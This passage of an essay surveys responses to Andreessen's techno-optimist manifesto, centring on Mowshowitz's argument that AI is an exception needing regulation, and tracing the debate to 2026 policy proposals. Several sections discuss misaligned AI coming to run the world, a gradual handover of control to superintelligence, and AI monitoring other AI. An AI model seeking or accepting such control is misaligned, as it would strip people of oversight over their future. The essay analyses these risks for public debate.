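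The remaining objection is about power. When Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy suggested licences for advanced AI and security features built into the most powerful chips, Cowen saw a call for a complete surveillance society. Mowshowitz thought this was an absurd description of a tentative list of ideas, and said that critics should propose something better. He gave a more substantial reply later, in the Balsa update, arguing that if dangerous models are available to everyone, governments will end up watching what everyone does with them: "you force the policing of every computer." Watching a few companies with enormous data centres would intrude on far fewer people.

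If Mowshowitz is right about how dangerous the models will become, this is a good reason to put controls on the companies that train them. But those companies, and the officials who supervise them, would then hold a technology that nobody else could have. He prefers this because a handful of developers might agree to be careful, whereas among millions of people someone would eventually do the worst thing possible. He also wants the rules to apply in every country, and when people say that can't be done, he replies that the alternative is unthinkable. That explains why he wants it tried, but it doesn't address a libertarian's worry about who would keep the regulators honest.

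## How did others answer the manifesto, and where did the argument go?

Many of the writers who answered the manifesto in the autumn of 2023 liked technology as much as Andreessen did. They disagreed with him about whether technology's good record is a reason to trust each new invention, especially AI.

Five days after publishing the manifesto, Andreessen returned to the subject in *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (2023), a podcast with his business partner, Ben Horowitz. They discussed how technology could improve people's lives, help marginalised communities and encourage people to take on bigger questions about the universe, hopes that few of his critics disputed.

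### Support with conditions

The economics writer Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto as the kind of enthusiasm people needed after the gloomy 2010s. But it didn't quite express his own view, so he defined the term himself in *Thoughts on techno-optimism* (2023). He separates the belief that plenty of useful technology remains to be discovered from the belief that it will make the world better. For instance, he expects huge advances in autonomous drones but thinks people will mostly use them for war. He also distinguishes optimism that progress will come whatever people do from optimism that it will come if they choose the right policies, and his own is mostly the second kind.

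By this definition Mowshowitz is a techno-optimist too. He expects AI to become enormously capable, and he thinks the outcome depends on what people do before then. Andreessen, by contrast, promises unconditionally that people will "always" be the masters of technology.

Smith also draws a different lesson from the fact that inventors keep little of the value they create. Andreessen treats this as proof that markets are generous. Smith points out that people who can't profit from their discoveries will make too few of them, so governments have to pay for research. He therefore takes the state, bureaucracy and monopolies off the list of enemies. Public money helped produce the mRNA vaccines and the internet, and Bell Labs could afford to invent the transistor because its parent company was a monopoly. He wants a competent bureaucracy to replace the lawsuits that NEPA allows, a position close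 to Balsa Research's.

Smith supports technology because it gives humanity more choices. He argues that scientists who refuse to build AI or nuclear weapons are deciding that society can't be trusted to use them well, whereas "Innovation requires faith in society". This is a fair criticism of a researcher who quietly withholds a discovery, but it has less force against Mowshowitz, who wants governments to set the limits, because a law on AI is also a choice that society makes. Smith's principle may even support an exception for AI, because if an AI took control of the future, people would have fewer choices and no way to vote for more.

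### Good on the whole, or good every time?

Yglesias had started several articles in 2023 about what he called the techno-optimist's fallacy, but he kept abandoning them because he doubted that anyone believed it. The manifesto convinced him that someone did. In *The techno-optimist’s fallacy*, Yglesias (2023) describes the mistake as starting from the true claim that technological progress has been good on the whole and concluding that every instance of it is good. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a sum can be positive even when some of the numbers in it are negative.

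His plainest example is fentanyl, which drug makers have become much better at producing and distributing over the past decade. He doubts that any techno-optimist in San Francisco is pleased about that. He agrees with Andreessen that activists crippled nuclear power in the 1970s, and he is angry about it. But he thinks some regulation is necessary, because somebody has to store the waste and nobody should be able to buy a tactical nuclear weapon at Walmart.

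Yglesias compares AI to aliens with advanced technology who are about to land. He thinks people would be excited but also frightened, since the arrival of ships that could cross the ocean was terrible news for the native peoples of the Americas. He doesn't claim to know whether AI companies can build superintelligence, but he thinks the attempt is plainly risky and that people can't decide whether to make it based on enthusiasm for progress: "You can’t answer specific questions at such a high level of generality."

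One of his readers objected that this was a straw man. The reader said that techno-optimists know some inventions do harm but don't trust activists and officials to decide which ones. This is a much stronger position, and the history of NEPA gives it some support.

Andreessen has another defence in a passage that Yglesias quotes, which says there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". Fentanyl kills people, but chemists also invented naloxone, which reverses an overdose. Someone who reasons this way can admit that many inventions do harm and still want technology to advance faster, provided that people stay alive and in charge long enough to invent the remedy. With superintelligence they might not, so this defence doesn't apply to Mowshowitz's exception.

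The statistician Nate Silver counted about 108 statements in the manifesto and agreed with roughly 91 of them, or 84%. He rejected those he found exaggerated, and he objected to accelerationism where it concerned existential risk from AI. The percentage overstates how much the two men agree, because the statements aren't equally important. For example, a reader could accept everything Andreessen writes about markets and energy and still reject his claim that any slowing of AI is a form of murder.

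Others made similar distinctions. According to Fortune (2023), Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, replied that he was also a techno-optimist, but that long-term optimism was no reason to ignore risks. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) wanted the same abundance as Andreessen but defended risk management and tech ethics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen that February, published a rebuttal of his views on AI, and Andreessen blocked him on Twitter.

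Holden Karnofsky, who worked at Open Philanthropy, set out the exception most explicitly. His *We’re Not Ready* (2023) appeared only 11 days after the manifesto but doesn't mention it. By default, he assumes that scientific progress is good and that worries about it are overblown. He calls AI "a big exception" because it could transform the world with unprecedented speed. His only other exception is biology that could help someone make advanced bioweapons, which could also do enormous damage very quickly. His focus on speed keeps the exceptions few, since people can usually correct mistakes that unfold slowly.

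Karnofsky estimated a 10% to 90% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers didn't intend, would end up running the world if developers built it soon. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a worldwide pause on improving AI's general capabilities. But he feared that campaigning for one might produce only a partial pause. If a law stopped large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, developers could leap ahead as soon as the law lapsed.

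As a compromise, Karnofsky backed responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to pausing if its models become dangerous before its protections are ready. He thought governments should later impose stricter rules. He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic, which had adopted such a policy, so Andreessen might have called him a bootlegger. But Karnofsky would have preferred a pause, which would also have stopped Anthropic's work on more powerful models.

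Some replies to Karnofsky support Andreessen's fear that an exception would not stay narrow. One reader wanted the public to stigmatise AI researchers, funders and suppliers until the industry shut down, possibly for decades. Another predicted that AI would then go the way of nuclear fission, with "no way to unring the alarm bell".

### A creed for the people in charge

Yglesias and Karnofsky accept that technology usually makes life better and argue about the exceptions. The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks that who gains from any technology depends on politics. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, calls the manifesto the creed of a secular religion. He compares Andreessen to the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon in nineteenth-century France, who thought that an elite with engineering knowledge should reorganise society. Hayek mocked their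 beliefs as the "religion of the engineers", yet Andreessen lists Hayek as a patron saint. Farrell concedes a large difference, since the Saint-Simonians glorified the state and Andreessen glorifies markets, but he thinks both use a grand future to dismiss present disagreements.

Calling an essay a creed doesn't show that its beliefs are false. Farrell's better argument comes from *Power and Progress*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that new machines enrich ordinary workers only when those workers can organise and find allies. Early factory owners used new methods of surveillance to get more work out of people, and companies now use AI to watch or replace their staff. This is a gap in the manifesto. Even if society receives 98% of the value of an innovation, as Nordhaus estimated, a particular worker may receive none of it.

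On this view, AI needs political control for the same reason that power looms did. Farrell's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being possible or on any estimate of extinction risk. But it also gives no particular reason to stop developing AI at a certain level of capability. Sharing the profits of AI fairly wouldn't guarantee that a society kept control of it.

The critic Bill Benzon faulted both the enthusiasts and the worriers, Mowshowitz's side. Benzon (2023), *Tech Utopians and AI Doomers are two sides of the same coin*, made the comparison in response to Yglesias's article. In a comment on Farrell's post, he called both groups insular and obsessed with technology and intelligence. They do share a good deal, including the belief that AI may become immensely powerful. That belief could be mistaken, but Benzon would have to show that it is, and the groups' shared culture isn't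 evidence about what AI can do.

### Buterin and the accelerationists

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, offered an alternative in "My techno-optimism", published in late November 2023. He agreed with Andreessen that delaying most technologies does great harm. Like Mowshowitz, he made an exception for AI, because it is a new kind of mind that might overtake people, and because a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors. He added that even a benevolent superintelligence could reduce people to something like pets. He found hints of this in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which Farrell suspected had shaped Silicon Valley's hopes.

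Buterin argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit won't always lead in the right direction. He proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc: speeding up the technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples included vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true online. People look for a powerful ruler to protect them when attack is easy, but easier defence lets them stay safe without giving anyone so much power. Better defences would also reduce the need for surveillance, which partly answers the libertarian objection to Mowshowitz's rules.

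Mowshowitz named his next weekly roundup "A Vision from Vitalik" after Buterin's essay. Both men make an exception for AI in their techno-optimism, but d/acc doesn't remove Mowshowitz's main worry. He had predicted in April that companies would hand over one decision after another to AI because their competitors had done so. The defenses d/acc favors, such as clean air and secure software, protect people against an attacker but wouldn't help much with that.

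In January 2025 Buterin went further, suggesting that if softer rules such as legal liability proved insufficient, governments might want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running, and the bodies could grant it only to all the chips at once, so no one could shut down just a rival's chips. The plan would require the kind of worldwide agreement that critics of Mowshowitz call impossible.

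In December 2023 Mowshowitz turned to e/acc, after Forbes had identified @BasedBeffJezos as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. He condemned the magazine for exposing a pseudonymous writer, even one whose policies he thought might kill everyone. He also argued that e/acc had become loud by grouping people with contradictory views under one label. Some of them would accept human extinction if machines carried on in our place. Others are sure that technology always works out well for people, and still others don't believe in superintelligence and just want useful tools.

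The manifesto contains the same contradiction. Andreessen lists Verdon and his co-founder among his patron saints, and they had written that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. Yet Andreessen promises that the machines will work for us.

### From essays to laws and elections

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill close to what Mowshowitz had asked for. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Mowshowitz supported it. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, arguing that it would hurt start-ups and open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting among other things that it applied only to the largest models. That objection was awkward for Mowshowitz, who had proposed a narrow rule to keep an exception from spreading.

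In August 2025 Andreessen's firm helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who want light national rules for AI and opposes those who favour stricter state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill for the most advanced AI models. Andreessen's bootlegger argument also applies to his own firm, with the same weakness, because the firm invests in AI companies and stands to gain from lighter rules.

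Andreessen's views have changed little. Talking to Joe Rogan in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), he predicted that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive and described it more as a way to extend human thinking than as a replacement for people. In *Beyond P(doom)* (June 2026), a conversation with Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, including regulation, policy choices and shortages of infrastructure.

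Andreessen has become more careful about how quickly he expects AI to change the world. The manifesto predicted an "intelligence takeoff", but in April 2026 he argued that utopians and doomers both expect change to come too quickly. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarises his reason as the "messy reality of 8 billion people". This is a sensible point about how long hospitals and schools take to adopt a new tool, but it is less reassuring about AI research, where a few companies can use each model to help build the next without waiting for anyone else. By November 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. That month Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if nothing slowed the trend.

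### Mowshowitz and the handover

Mowshowitz still holds to his exception and now states it more starkly. In 2023 he wanted governments to register the largest training runs and be able to halt them. In early December 2026 he wrote about "handoverism", the plan to let AI systems take charge of the world and hope that they run it well. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Being Against Handoverism* that the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as doomed is not to build superintelligence at all.

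As in 2023, his argument doesn't depend on the AI being disobedient. He expects strong pressure to give a superintelligence more and more control even if it shared its developers' aims, and he thinks the known ways of resisting would be unstable or lead to something worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon described the same pressure, writing that whatever an organisation's original goal, it ends up "giving more of oneself" to the machine future.

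Mowshowitz doesn't object to leaving some decisions to AI. When Axios reported that people at Anthropic wanted to surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems, he called the framing uncharitable and asked what readers thought his own AI coding session was doing at that moment. He also hasn't lost hope. In his Thanksgiving roundup, *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave thanks that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed".

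By then OpenAI was proposing an exception of its own. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, published *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits together and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Brockman had been one of the first backers of Leading the Future, alongside Andreessen's firm.

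In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the post "excellent" and was glad to see more people oppose a handover. He was praising that stance, but he doubts whether limits of this sort would work. The computer scientist Boaz Barak had suggested using well-behaved AI to monitor other AI and stay ahead of it, a plan somewhat similar to d/acc. Mowshowitz admired Barak's essay but pointed out that it needed a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak didn't know how to set or enforce.

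OpenAI's leaders also wrote that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Mowshowitz drew the opposite conclusion from the same worry about control. He wrote in *AI #197* that if nobody has a good plan even for a superintelligence that shares our aims, it would be "kind of insane to keep trying to build a superintelligence".
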